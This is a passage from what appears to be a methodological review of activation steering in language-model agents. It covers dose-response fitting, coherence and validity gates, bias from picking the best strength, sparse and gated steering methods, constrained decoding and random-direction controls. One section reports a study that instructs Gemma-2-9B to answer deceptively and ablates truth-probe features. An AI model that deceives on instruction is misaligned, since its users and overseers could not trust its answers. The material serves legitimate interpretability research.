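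response(α) = r₀ + (r₁ − r₀) / (1 + exp(−s(α − m)))

At the midpoint, α = m, the response is halfway between the two levels. If the midpoint is lower for an agent than for chat, the agent needs a lower steering strength to reach half the effect.

| Model | Chat midpoint | Agent midpoint | Shift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | +1.01 (0.78 to 1.27) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | −0.2 (−1.3 to 0.8) |
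| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | −12.4 (−13.7 to −10.9) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | −886 (−945 to −806) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 16.7 | 37.1 | +20.4, excluded |

Each model has its own dose scale, so the shift can be compared between models as a ratio but not as an absolute size. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma both reached half their effect in the agent at about 62% of the chat dose, while Llama needed about 21% more.

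Comparing models at a single dose is misleading because their curves have different midpoints. At a dose of 25, the Qwen2.5-7B agent is past its midpoint and the chat model has not reached its own, so steering looks much stronger in the agent. At a high enough dose, both curves have leveled off and the difference nearly disappears. At one pair of doses, the ratios for Llama and Qwen2.5-7B were 1.00 and 1.04, although their midpoints had moved in opposite directions.

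One possible cause of the shifts is that activations were smaller in the agent setting, at 0.86 to 0.91 times their length in chat, so the same dose was larger relative to them. That would lower the midpoint in every agent, so it cannot explain Llama's increase. A second possible cause, which is harder to dismiss, is that the agent prompt lacked the chat prompt's instruction to comply. This alone could make an agent refuse at a lower dose.

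Llama shows the only accepted increase in the midpoint, and that increase depends partly on the choice of doses. Without the highest doses, the estimate is +1.35 with an interval of −0.03 to +1.59, which includes zero. There is therefore stronger evidence that the midpoint can move than that it moves in both directions.

### The validity ceiling and an excluded result

A midpoint is useful only if the output is still meaningful at that dose, so Pinto set a validity ceiling for each test. At each dose, Pinto took the gap between the agent and chat response rates under the real direction and subtracted the median gap under random directions of the same size. The ceiling is the first dose above the peak of this difference at which it drops to zero or below, meaning that the real direction separates the two settings no better than the median random one.

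Pinto accepted a result only if both midpoints were below the ceiling. No tested dose reached a ceiling for Gemma or the two Qwen models, so passing this check is weaker evidence for them than for Llama.

OLMo-2-7B failed the check. Its agent response, measured relative to the unsteered rate, was 0.995 at dose 30 and −0.005 at dose 43. Between those doses, the share of coherent agent runs fell from 23% to 1%. If the response measured behavior, it would mean that the agent refused almost everything at dose 30 and almost nothing at dose 43.

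The curve used only coherent runs. At dose 30, these were 23% of the runs, or about 46. At dose 43, only two agent runs were coherent. The published values are consistent with all the coherent runs at dose 30 being refusals and neither of the two at dose 43 being one. If so, the apparent reversal would rest on two runs. Even the figure of 0.995 at dose 30 leaves out more than three quarters of the runs, and dropping them can bias the result, as with the broken folder runs discussed earlier.

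The fitting procedure gave more weight to doses with less uncertainty, but with only two runs it could not compute the uncertainty at dose 43. The code replaced the missing value with the smallest value allowed, so the least reliable point got the most weight. In chat, no run was coherent at dose 43, so the chat curve had no point there.

As a result, the fitted agent curve sloped downward, from 0.727 to 0. Its midpoint of 37.1 marked the collapse of the output, not the onset of refusal, and produced a shift of +20.4. Using the point where the observed responses first crossed one half instead gave a shift of −3.6, in the opposite direction. Only a quarter of 56 ways of analyzing the data agreed on the sign, compared with at least 93% for every accepted result.

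Pinto excluded the result and did not substitute −3.6 for it, reasoning that the data do not identify a shift at all. This removed what would have been the largest example of an agent needing a higher dose than chat, at +20.4. Dose-response curves should show the number of coherent runs at every point, because the fitted midpoint and its narrow interval of +18.9 to +21.8 would not, on their own, have given readers any reason to doubt this result.

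### Coherence gates

Under a coherence gate, researchers interpret an effect only if coherence or validity stays above a stated threshold. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used one in *Decodability is Not Causality* to test whether a model uses the features that a probe reads. They gave Gemma-2-9B factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively, and examined its choice between "True" and "False".

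The researchers ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely they aligned with a probe for truth and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. They then ablated features that ranked high on both lists ("shared"), features that ranked high only for the probe ("probe-only"), and random features. They counted an answer as flipped if the model's preference between "True" and "False" reversed.

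Ablating 16 shared features flipped 13% of answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating equally large sets of other features flipped about 6% for probe-only features and 1% for random ones. The gate required the output to remain a valid "True" or "False" token. Validity was 1.00 throughout, so unreadable answers cannot explain the flips.

General disturbance is also unlikely to explain the difference between the sets. Removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe flipped fewer answers than removing the shared set, even though the probe-aligned features accounted for 13.9% of the activation's length and the shared set for 5.7%. The gap was narrower on statements that the researchers had not used to rank the features, where removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

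Tiwari and colleagues also cite the direction of the flips as evidence of a causal role. In one test, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements. If every answer had been equally likely to flip, about 80 of the 90 flips would have gone from "True" to "False".

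Their experiment also shows that the flip rate can rise and then fall without the output collapsing. As they removed more shared features, the rate climbed to 31% at 96 features and then fell to 10% at 126, but the model still gave clear "True" or "False" answers at every step. Removing the last features pushed the answer the opposite way and partly canceled the earlier effect. Without the validity measurements, this curve would look much like the one for misaligned answers in Qwen3.5-27B.

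A gate on one token suits a question with a one-token answer, but it provides little assurance about an agent that writes freely. Zero failures across the evaluation set's 1,600 answers would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.19% (the upper end of a 95% interval). If an agent faced that risk at every token, about 94% of 30-token calls would be intact, but only 57% of runs with ten such calls would be. The real risk could be much lower or higher, since producing a closing brace is a different task from answering "True". The gate also doesn't test whether the model can read a tool's reply, recover from an error or decide when to stop.

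A validity gate would have to cover the whole run to support a claim about a free-running agent. Even then, a gate that requires 90% validity allows up to 10% of runs to be broken. If those runs are scored as "no action", they alone can lower the action rate by up to 10 percentage points, so a measured drop of 5 points could come entirely from broken runs.

A threshold on an average score is even looser. If three-quarters of the answers score 100 and a quarter score 0, the mean is 75, which many studies would accept. The share of outputs above a cutoff is more informative than the mean.

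### Picking the best strength

Many researchers use a gate to choose the steering strength as well as to interpret the result. They try several strengths and keep the one with the largest effect among those that pass the gate. Taimeskhanov and colleagues similarly recommend ruling out strengths that cause clear degeneration, then maximizing the concept within a limit on lost quality. Choosing the strength this way is sensible for building a useful system, but it biases an estimate of the effect.

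In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tried to steer two models toward 36 writing preferences, such as rhyme or a formal tone. For each vector, they first tested five strengths at each of two layers, with five randomly chosen questions per setting. Among the settings with a mean coherence of at least 75, a stricter threshold than the usual 50, they kept the one that produced the strongest trait. They then searched nearby strengths in smaller steps.

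With only five questions, chance strongly affects the results. If individual trait scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of five scores has a standard error of about 9 points. If all ten initial settings are equally good, the highest of their averages will then exceed the true value by about 14 points on average. If coherence scores have the same standard deviation, a setting whose true mean coherence is 70 would pass the threshold of 75 about 29% of the time.

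The results are consistent with this problem. Some vectors gave incoherent output even at their chosen settings, particularly in Qwen2.5-7B. Many traits also became weaker when the models wrote summaries and emails instead of answering the short questions. Selection by chance would produce such a drop, but the change of task or the different judge used for the new tasks could also explain it, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

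Pinto raises the same concern about Agarwal's study of steering vectors transferred between models. The study's method had a win rate of 71.0% at the best strength for each pair of models, but an average effect of −0.004 at a fixed strength. Win rate and average effect are different measures, so comparing these figures does not show how much of the success came from choosing the best strength.

Searching for the strength with the largest effect also introduces a bias that more data will not remove. If the effect keeps growing up to the threshold for broken output, the search will select a strength right at that threshold, where the apparent effect is largest and breakage is as common as the threshold allows.

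Testing the chosen strength on new items removes the bias from selecting a lucky score, but not the damage to output at the edge of the usable range. Reporting results across the full range of strengths helps with both problems. In the tool-use experiment by Chen and colleagues, the extra searches at positive strengths were mainly for questions about obscure subjects that the model could not answer unaided. Because this pattern appeared at several strengths, it is hard to attribute to one lucky setting.

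*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares steering methods at equal coherence. For each method, it runs a binary search over strengths from 0 to 10 to find where average coherence is close to a chosen target, then interpolates the trait score at that target from the nearest measurements above and below. This way, no method gains an advantage from having more strengths to choose from or from tolerating more incoherence. The search assumes that coherence falls steadily as strength rises. For agents, the target would have to be the validity rate, because two methods with equal coherence scores can break very different numbers of tool calls.

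## Steering and decoding methods that keep output well formed

Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token of every input, whether or not that input needs it. Newer methods are meant to do less damage by steering fewer inputs or tokens, changing fewer numbers in the activation vector, or keeping the steered vector close to those the model normally produces. Decoding methods instead restrict the model's output to text the harness can parse.

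Almost any method that weakens steering will break less output. A fair comparison therefore uses strengths at which two methods change the behavior by the same amount, and measures which one leaves more runs valid. Researchers more often compare methods at equal strength or under the same limit on damage.

### Steering fewer inputs and tokens

*ASA* changes a single activation vector per reply. Before the model writes anything, a probe reads the activations at the last token of the prompt and estimates p, the probability that the request needs a tool. The method then applies

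h' = h + g·α·u

Here u combines a direction for the type of task, such as math or translation, with a general direction toward calling tools. The gate g is +1 if p is above a threshold τ, −1 if p is below 1 − τ, and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.6, the method steers a request with p = 0.9 toward a tool call, steers one with p = 0.2 away from a tool call, and does not steer one with p = 0.5.

The published rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B imply a test set of 96 requests that needed a tool and 96 that did not. At strength 4, they correspond to these counts:

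| | Needed calls | Unnecessary calls | Calls naming an allowed tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11 | 14 | 24 of 25 (96%) |
| Steering with the gate | 34 | 5 | 29 of 39 (74%) |
| Steering without the gate | 35 | 48 | 60 of 83 (72%) |

Steering produced almost the same number of needed calls with and without the gate, so the two can be compared at nearly equal effect. The gate prevented 43 unnecessary calls but hardly improved the quality of the calls that were made. About a quarter of them named a tool not allowed for the task, compared with one in 25 before steering. The reported share of calls in a valid format also fell from 100% to 88%, although *ASA* describes validity as stable. The headline F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.18 to 0.50. It does not reflect these errors because it counts any reply that contains the function-call marker.

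The gate also makes the result harder to interpret. The probe distinguishes the two kinds of request almost perfectly, and its output determines which way the method pushes. Better decisions may therefore come from the probe's accuracy, even if the model makes little use of the same information. To learn what the direction does, researchers should push every item the same way and report the results separately for requests that need a tool and those that do not.

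Another way to steer less is to skip tokens at random. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, use the rule

h'ₜ = hₜ + mₜαv

where mₜ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, drawn separately for each token t. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half of the tokens kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxic text. Steering toward fear or sadness needed more, with about 70% of tokens keeping at least 75% of the effect. In Gemma 2 2B, perplexity and repetition both rose steadily with the share of tokens steered.

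Steering only some tokens could help an agent keep its tool calls well formed. If each steered token has a 1% chance of breaking a 30-token call, steering every token leaves 74% of calls intact, and steering a random half leaves 86%.

The experiment does not show that the random skipping itself helps. Eshraghi and colleagues chose the strength with every token steered and then kept it fixed, so steering fewer tokens also meant a weaker push overall. If half of the push keeps 95% of the effect, the original strength was probably higher than necessary, and steering every token at half strength might have worked as well. It might even do less damage. In the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues described earlier, the added prediction error grows with α² at small strengths. Steering half of the tokens at strength α would then add error proportional to ½α² per token on average, while steering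 all of them at α/2 would add error proportional to ¼α². Eshraghi and colleagues also found that the best strength tends to rise as the share of steered tokens falls, which offsets some of the benefit of steering fewer tokens.

A third approach adjusts the size of the push to each token. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, blend the original activation with the steered one:

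h' = (1 − g(h))·h + g(h)·T(h)

T is any steering method, and g(h) is a number between 0 and 1 from a classifier trained to recognize the unwanted content. If T simply adds αv, the rule becomes h' = h + g(h)αv, so a token with g = 0.9 is steered at 90% strength and one with g = 0.05 at 5%. Training the classifiers in the toxicity experiments required only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences.

For each method, the researchers looked for the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5% or lowering scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by more than 3%. The simple method of adding a fixed vector gave these toxicity scores:

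| Model | No steering | Fixed push | Scaled push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

The scaled push gave lower toxicity, with slightly lower perplexity in all three models and nearly the same MMLU scores. The researchers also compared the methods at equal effect by varying the strength, and report that scaling gave lower perplexity and better MMLU scores at any given level of toxicity.

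However, Wikipedia and MMLU mostly contain text that the gate is designed to leave alone, so they are weak tests of damage to the replies that the method does steer. In a demonstration, the researchers steered a model away from bananas. On a story about an old man in a forest, the fixed push made the model write about programming, while the scaled push let it continue the story. On a prompt about a monkey's bananas, where the gate opened, the scaled push produced "He lives in the file . 1 .txt and goes to file", which avoids bananas but makes no sense.

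An agent study could have the same problem. If the gate opens on 5% of steps and steering breaks half of those, the overall validity rate falls by only 2.5 percentage points, but half of the steps under study are unusable. Researchers who use a gate should therefore report the validity rate for the steps on which it opened.

### Changing fewer numbers or staying in the usual range

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, change at most 100 numbers in the model's activations. Their method, AUSteer, compares activations on pairs of good and bad answers and selects the coordinates that differ most consistently. It then multiplies each selected coordinate:

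h'ᵢ = (1 + γᵢ)hᵢ

If coordinate i is higher for the good answer in 90% of pairs, γᵢ is 0.9α. If it is lower in 80% of pairs, γᵢ is −0.8α. All other coordinates stay the same.

In Gemma2-9B, AUSteer raised average accuracy on five reasoning and math tests from 78.2% to 84.0%, compared with 82.1% for the best competing method, which changes whole attention heads. Some of the gain may come from better formatting, because an exact-match score rewards a model for giving a bare "yes" or "no". Three people also rated the quality of open-ended writing on a five-point scale. AUSteer scored 4.3 on Gemma, while two competing methods scored 4.2 and 4.4. The differences on the other two models were also at most 0.2 points. These ratings compare only steering methods, so they do not show how much quality any of them lost relative to the unsteered model.

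Changing only a few coordinates can still move the activation vector a long way. Raising one coordinate from 5 to 50 moves the vector by 45 units, whereas adding 0.5 to each of 4,096 coordinates moves it by only 32. Feng and colleagues also multiplied single coordinates by up to 100,000, and the model's predictions converged on a set of tokens specific to each coordinate, much as they do when a full steering vector is too strong.

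Other methods limit the size of the steered vector directly. Norm preservation rescales it to its original length:

h' = ‖h‖ · (h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖

In the earlier example with h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), steering at strength 2 gives (5, 4), and rescaling to the original length of 5 gives about (3.9, 3.1). Rescaling therefore shrinks the second coordinate from 4 to 3.1, although steering was meant to change only the first. Even with rescaling, a very strong push erases nearly everything except the steering direction, as in the earlier example at strength 100.

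Many models already rescale the activation vector before each layer processes it, so the next layer would receive almost the same input with or without norm preservation. The main difference is that if steering doubles the vector's length and nothing restores it, whatever the later layers add counts for only half as much, so they are less able to correct the damage.

Eshraghi and colleagues used norm preservation in all their steered conditions, so their results do not isolate its effect. It was not enough to prevent degradation, since perplexity and repetition still rose as they steered more tokens. The same conditions included a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. This penalty may help prose, but it is risky for an agent because JSON has to repeat quotation marks and braces.

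Clamping controls how far the activation extends along the steering direction. With v of unit length, one version is

h' = h + (c − h·v)v

Clamping sets the component of the activation h along the direction v to a chosen value c, which can come from the range seen in ordinary text. A token already at c stays unchanged, and c = 0 gives the ablation formula from earlier. With h = (3, 4), v = (1, 0) and c = 5, the result is (5, 4). Even if c is in the ordinary range, it can be unusual in combination with the rest of the vector.

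Distribution matching changes activations to resemble those from text with the desired behavior. LinEAS, one of the methods that Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested, multiplies each coordinate by a learned number and adds another. It learns these numbers by reducing the distance between the steered activations for toxic text and the unsteered activations for harmless text. Under the same limits as before, it left less toxicity than the fixed push in Qwen 2.5 1.5B (9.8% against 13.7%) but more in Gemma (6.5% against 4.5%) and Qwen 2.5 7B (15.6% against 14.2%). The Gemma comparison is slightly uneven because the fixed push raised perplexity by nearly the permitted maximum, while LinEAS did not raise it. These results do not establish that matching the usual distribution protects output better than adding a vector.

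### Switching from one tool to another

Methods designed for tool calls can aim at the few tokens where the agent commits to an action. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, the researchers average a model's activations over two or three requests for each tool. To switch from tool a to tool b, they add part of the difference between the averages:

h' = h + α(μ_b − μ_a)

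They do this once, at the last token of the prompt, usually with α = 0.7. The model then writes the rest of the call without steering.

The conference abstract reports a success rate of 77–100% across 12 models, for single requests with a list of tool names and no descriptions. It also reports that the JSON arguments match the new tool's schema. The 56–78% given earlier comes from a later version that requires the complete tool name to match. The original score accepted a match with the beginning of the target's name, so it could not always distinguish tools such as `get_weather` and `get_news`.

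The gap between the two rules can be much larger on lists of real tools. On one list with three tools from each of several domains, Gemma 3 4B wrote the beginning of the right name in all 30 tests but the complete name in only 11. The last-layer method also fails when both tool names begin with the same word, because a push at that layer changes only the next token, which is the same for both tools. On a set of JSON tool descriptions, it switched none of 116 such calls, compared with 38–70 of 93, depending on the model, when the names began with different words.

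This also explains why the arguments can fit the tool without being steered themselves. Once the model has written `send_email`, a recipient and a subject are the likely continuation. The later version reports adapted arguments in only some models, and also finds them when the experimenters simply supply the tool's name. The matching schema is therefore good evidence that the model can still write a call, but adds little evidence about the steering direction.

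The setup prevents some kinds of breakage. Each prompt already ends with `{"tool": "`, so the model cannot answer in plain text, refuse or forget to open the call. This is reasonable for studying which tool a model chooses, but it cannot show whether a free-running agent could still start a call under steering. The score also covers only the tool's name, not whether the whole call parses or runs. A failed switch could be a call to the original tool, a call to a third tool or a meaningless name, and experimenters should count these separately.

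The researchers also had models continue stored customer-service conversations. Steering moved 31–43% of 1,138 calls to the target, depending on the model, and 29–40% of those that came fourth or later in a conversation. The direction therefore still works with a longer history, although another model had written the earlier turns and each test ended after one call.

### Steering the decision to call a tool

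Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, intervene where the model chooses its next kind of step. They are the same researchers who raised tool-call rates in Qwen3-4B. Here they instruct models to start each step with a heading, such as "### Reasoning", "### Code" or "### Final Response". At the token "###", the model has not yet written which step comes next. The researchers average the activations at that token before reasoning steps and before code steps, and add the difference:

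h' = h + (μ_reasoning − μ_code)

This leaves the tokens inside the code or the answer unsteered. On math problems, the average number of tool calls in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 1.93 to 0.35, while accuracy fell only from 51.0% to 48.3%. Mistral-Small lost more accuracy, dropping from 76.0% to 65.4% as its average number of calls fell from 1.55 to 0.13.

The validity rate must be at least as high as the accuracy, because an answer has to be readable to be scored as correct. The steered Llama runs had 48.3% accuracy, so at least that share must have been valid. This minimum is much less helpful for Mistral-7B, whose calls fell from 3.90 to 0.56 while its accuracy went from 13.3% to 11.8%. A model that is usually wrong can lose a lot of valid output without a visible drop in accuracy.

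In a further test, Chen and colleagues changed the output format and the format from which they built the vector. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on math problems were:

| Vector built from | Output format | Tool calls per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings | Headings | 3.15 → 0.225 | 50.8% → 49.5% |
| Headings | JSON | 1.05 → 0.38 | 33.0% → 32.5% |
| JSON | JSON | 1.05 → 0.30 | 33.0% → 1.0% |
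| JSON | Headings | 3.15 → 2.66 | 50.8% → 52.3% |

In JSON output, the vector built from JSON reduced tool calls by 72%, compared with 64% for the other vector. But it also almost eliminated correct answers, which the other vector did not, and the researchers attribute this to frequent malformed output. The paper does not give a rate of malformed output for either vector, so we don't know how much of the 72% drop comes from broken calls.

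Changing the format mattered as much as steering. Without any intervention, switching from headings to JSON cut tool calls by two-thirds and lowered accuracy by almost 18 points. Some of the unsteered JSON output may also have been malformed. A study that tunes steering with one format and tests it with another needs an unsteered baseline in the second format.

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, address the tendency of models to call tools when they should ask for missing information. They use a sparse autoencoder to find features that are more active before calls and features that are more active before requests for information. The margin m is the average activation of the first set minus that of the second. They then fit

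Pr(call) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βm + β₀)))

If β₀ is positive, the model is more likely than not to call a tool even when the two sets are equally active. For Qwen3.5-4B, the fitted probability at m = 0 is 89%, and it reaches 50% only at m = −0.533. The method cancels this bias by shifting the margin by

δ = −β₀ / β

which is −0.533 for this model. It pushes the call features down and the other features up at every token. An advantage of this approach is that the strength comes from the fitted curve, so the researchers do not search for whichever strength gives the largest effect.

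On held-out questions, Qwen3.5-4B's rate of correct decisions not to call a tool rose from 37.8% to 51.1%, while its rate of correct decisions to call one fell from 96.0% to 91.8%. A prompt that told the model to ask when details were missing had a larger effect, but it reduced correct decisions to call much more, to 68.1%.

Shi and colleagues also tried a simpler intervention that halves the activity of the call features. On Ministral-3-3B, it raised correct decisions not to call by 11.1 points and lowered correct decisions to call by 4.9 points. The more elaborate counter-bias method raised the former by 11.3 points and lowered the latter by 5.0, so it achieved about the same gain with no smaller loss.

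These scores don't show how many calls were malformed. A judge model classifies each reply as a tool call, a request for information, a direct answer or a statement that the tested model cannot help. The judge has to put garbled replies in one of these categories too. When a question needs no tool call, a garbled reply may improve the score if it is put in any category except "tool call".

A second test gives better evidence that valid calls survive. On 1,295 questions that required a tool, Shi and colleagues compared each steered reply with the unsteered one. In five of the six models, steering preserved 95.7% of calls. Among the preserved calls, the share with the right function and arguments fell by only 0.27 points on average, according to a judge given the tool's schema. This figure leaves out the 4.3% of calls that disappeared, just as a comparison on always-valid items would. The test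 also covers only questions that needed a call, whereas the method's benefit comes from questions that did not. In the sixth model, Gemma-3-1B, even a reduced version of the intervention removed 24% of calls and lowered the accuracy of function names and arguments by 21 points.

### Constrained decoding and forced readouts

Constrained decoding makes malformed calls impossible, whatever has happened inside the model. The researcher supplies a grammar, a set of rules that defines every acceptable output. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to an acceptable output, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest:

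q(z) = p(z) / V

Here p(z) is the model's own probability for an allowed token z, and V is the total probability of all allowed tokens. For example, after `{"name": "`, only tokens that continue the name of a listed tool are allowed. The model cannot stop before it has closed every brace, although a token limit can cut it off.

In a forced readout, the software scores each action on a fixed list and picks the one with the highest score, so the model doesn't write any text.

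Both methods are useful when the damage affects only the syntax. If steering makes a model leave out the last brace of a deletion call, constrained decoding restores the brace and recovers a choice that the model had already expressed. But both methods also return an action when the model would have written nonsense. Suppose an agent can choose among three actions, each a single token, and strong steering leaves almost all of the probability on word fragments:

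| Next token | No steering | No steering, constrained | Steering | Steering, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | 60% | 61% | 0.1% | 25% |
| `delete_file` | 30% | 31% | 0.2% | 50% |
| `finish` | 8% | 8% | 0.1% | 25% |
| Anything else | 2% | 0% | 99.6% | 0% |

Without constraints, 99.6% of the steered runs would be broken. Constrained decoding makes every run valid, and steering then raises the deletion rate from 31% to 50%. A forced readout exaggerates this change to 0% versus 100%, because it selects `read_file` every time without steering and `delete_file` every time with it. The whole effect depends on a difference of a tenth of a percentage point among tokens that the steered model would hardly ever write.

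The validity rate is 100% in both conditions, so it can't reveal the problem. Forcing changes k in the formula for scoring broken runs from a fixed 0 or 1 to a value that depends on these leftover probabilities. This is harder to correct afterwards because the log contains only well-formed actions.

An ordinary parser can also record a choice that the model never made. In one test of unsteered models in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, 352 of 500 replies from Qwen 3 4B reached the 200-token limit while the model was still reasoning. The parser searched the unfinished reasoning and returned the first tool on the list that appeared there. All 61 errors initially recorded for this model came from such replies. When the researchers stopped counting unfinished reasoning as a call and raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, the model completed 377 calls, 3 of which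 named the wrong tool.

A forced readout also has to compare the options at the right point in the output. In the same study, the researchers tried to predict wrong calls from the gap between the two highest tool scores. Comparing complete names gave an AUROC of 0.84–0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing only first-token probabilities gave 0.56–0.62, because models rarely began their replies with the tool's name.

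Constrained decoding can distort choices even in a healthy model, because it applies the rules one token at a time. Suppose a model begins a tool name with "delete" 60% of the time and otherwise calls `read_file`. After "delete", it continues with "_file" 5% of the time and with "_everything", which is not a tool, 95% of the time. Without constraints, 3% of runs are valid deletions and 40% are valid reads, so deletions make up about 7% of valid runs. Constrained decoding permits only "_file" after "delete", so the deletion rate becomes 60%. If steering makes the model more likely to invent names that begin with "delete", the constrained agent will appear more destructive.

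### Recording the probability before forcing

The remedy is to save the probability of valid actions before the software discards the rest. When the choice is a single token, this probability is V. In the three-action example, V falls from 98% to 0.4%, so the steered choices mean little.

For a longer call, the software can save V at every step and multiply the values:

W = V₁ × V₂ × … × Vₙ

If the constrained model samples its tokens at random, the average of W over many runs estimates how often the model would have produced valid output without the constraints. In the "delete" example, W is 0.05 for a deletion and 1 for a read. The average is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.43, which matches free writing, where 3% of runs are valid deletions and 40% are valid reads. Weighting each run by W also recovers the original deletion rate among valid runs, which is 0.03 / 0.43, or 7%. The calculation does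 not work with greedy decoding, which follows only one path.

A low value can occur without damage, because even an unsteered agent may put most of its probability on a refusal, a question or a plain answer that the list of actions leaves out. Allowing only one format can also exclude harmless variations, such as an extra space. Researchers should therefore let the model write freely on the same items and read some of the results. Fluent refusals indicate that the list of actions is too narrow for the question, while word fragments indicate that the choices were produced by forcing the output.

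Researchers can also use the saved probability as a coherence gate. They might interpret forced choices only on items where valid actions had at least 90% of the probability in both conditions, and report how many items failed. The result then applies only to the items that passed.

Even a high probability of valid output does not show that steering acted on the intended decision. Chen and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-70B at its headings with a random direction of the same size as their steering vector. The model made 1.68 tool calls per math problem and answered 74% correctly. In the main experiment, which may have used different problems, the unsteered model made 3.53 calls per problem and answered 67.5% correctly. Their steering vector reduced calls to 0.235 per problem, so it probably does more than disturb the model. But the random direction may have removed about half of the calls without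 lowering accuracy, and neither a format check nor a fluency measure would have distinguished that drop from a specific effect on the decision to use a tool.

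## Controls that separate a specific mechanism from general damage

Steering has a direction, a sign, a size and a location in the model. A control experiment changes one of these and keeps the others the same. If the altered steering shifts the agent's actions just as much, that part did not matter, and general damage becomes a better explanation. Each control tests a different rival explanation, so a convincing study needs several.

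The software that applies the vector can also cause damage, so the first control is to run it without steering. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, report that Llama-3.1-8B fell into repetition loops when they generated text with a library for editing activations. The same weights did not loop as often in ordinary software. They therefore used the library to generate both the steered and unsteered replies. If the unsteered replies had come from ordinary software, the loops would have looked like an effect of steering.

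### Random directions of the same size

Adding a random direction of the same size as the real one tests whether any push that large would have had the same effect. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) reports an experiment in which adding a direction to a Llama model raised the rate of one type of response from 0% to 86%, while a random direction of equal size changed nothing. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) describes a similar test on 72 altered prompts that a model got wrong. Moving the activations halfway toward those from the original prompt corrected 51.4% of the answers. Random pushes of the same size corrected 2.78%, and those at right angles to the real push corrected 1.56%. The direction mattered, but each prompt got its own push, so the result does not show that one shared vector would work.

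A single random direction is weak evidence, because random directions differ in their effects. Researchers can test K of them and compute

p = (1 + m) / (K + 1)

where m is the number of random directions with an effect at least as large as the real one's. With one random direction, p cannot fall below 0.5. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19.

"Random" can also mean several things. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares three versions:

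- **Any direction in the activation space.** This matches the real vector only in size.
- **A direction within the eight dimensions where activations vary most.** This also keeps the push within the model's main patterns of activity.
- **The steering vector recomputed with random signs.** The researcher flips a coin for each pair of contrasting prompts and reverses its difference on heads. This keeps the data and the method but removes the consistent link to the behavior.

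The coin-flip version is the closest match, but it can retain some of the real direction. Suppose each pair's difference has a part of length 1 that all pairs share and a part of length 2 that is unique to that pair. Averaging n pairs with random signs shrinks both parts by a factor of about √n, so their ratio stays near 1 to 2. After rescaling, the control typically has a cosine of about 0.45 or −0.45 with the shared direction, regardless of n. Such a control can itself steer the behavior, which makes the real vector look less specific than it is.

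### Matching on validity instead of size

A random push may break less output than the real one, even at the same size. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation vector, the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so very little of a random push lies along any one direction that later layers use. Models also absorb small disturbances, and *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) notes that they do this better in some directions than in others. In GPT-2, a much older model, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that pushing activations toward those from real text disturbed the output sooner than pushing them toward random points.

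*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) points out that moving from one real activation toward another also removes part of the original, which makes the disturbance larger. It proposes using the difference between two other real activations as a fairer baseline.

Suppose steering has no effect on an agent's choices but breaks many of its runs, and the scoring program counts a broken run as "no deletion":

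| Intervention | Strength | Valid runs | Deletions among valid runs | Measured deletion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98% | 50% | 49% |
| Real direction | 8 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Random direction, same size | 8 | 98% | 50% | 49% |
| Random direction, same validity | 30 | 60% | 50% | 30% |

The random direction reproduces the whole 19-point drop when it is strong enough to break as many runs as the real direction does. Comparing the two only at equal strength makes the drop look specific to the real direction.

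The earlier formula for scoring broken runs, vp + (1 − v)k with v for the validity rate, explains why this works. The difference in measured rates between the real direction (r) and the control (c) is

vᵣpᵣ − v_c p_c + (v_c − vᵣ)k

If both have the same validity rate v, this becomes v(pᵣ − p_c). The score for broken runs cancels out, and only the difference among valid runs remains.

Some bias can remain after matching. The two directions may break different tasks, so the valid runs would still not be comparable, and researchers should also compare items that are valid under both. The directions may also break output in different ways. For example, a very strong random push may produce word fragments where the real direction only causes a missing brace, and a scoring program may treat these differently.

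*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) comes close to this test by matching controls on damage to unrelated output. Raj steered four models toward or away from seven behaviors, including sycophancy and refusal. One set of control vectors matched the real vectors in magnitude, another came from shuffled labels, and a third changed the model's predictions on unrelated material by the same KL divergence as the real vectors did. The real vectors had substantially larger effects than all three.

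However, Raj measured behavior by comparing the scores of two answer options, which cannot detect broken output. Average KL divergence can also be small even when a brace is missing, as the earlier example showed. For an agent, matching the validity rate directly is better.

### Reversing the sign

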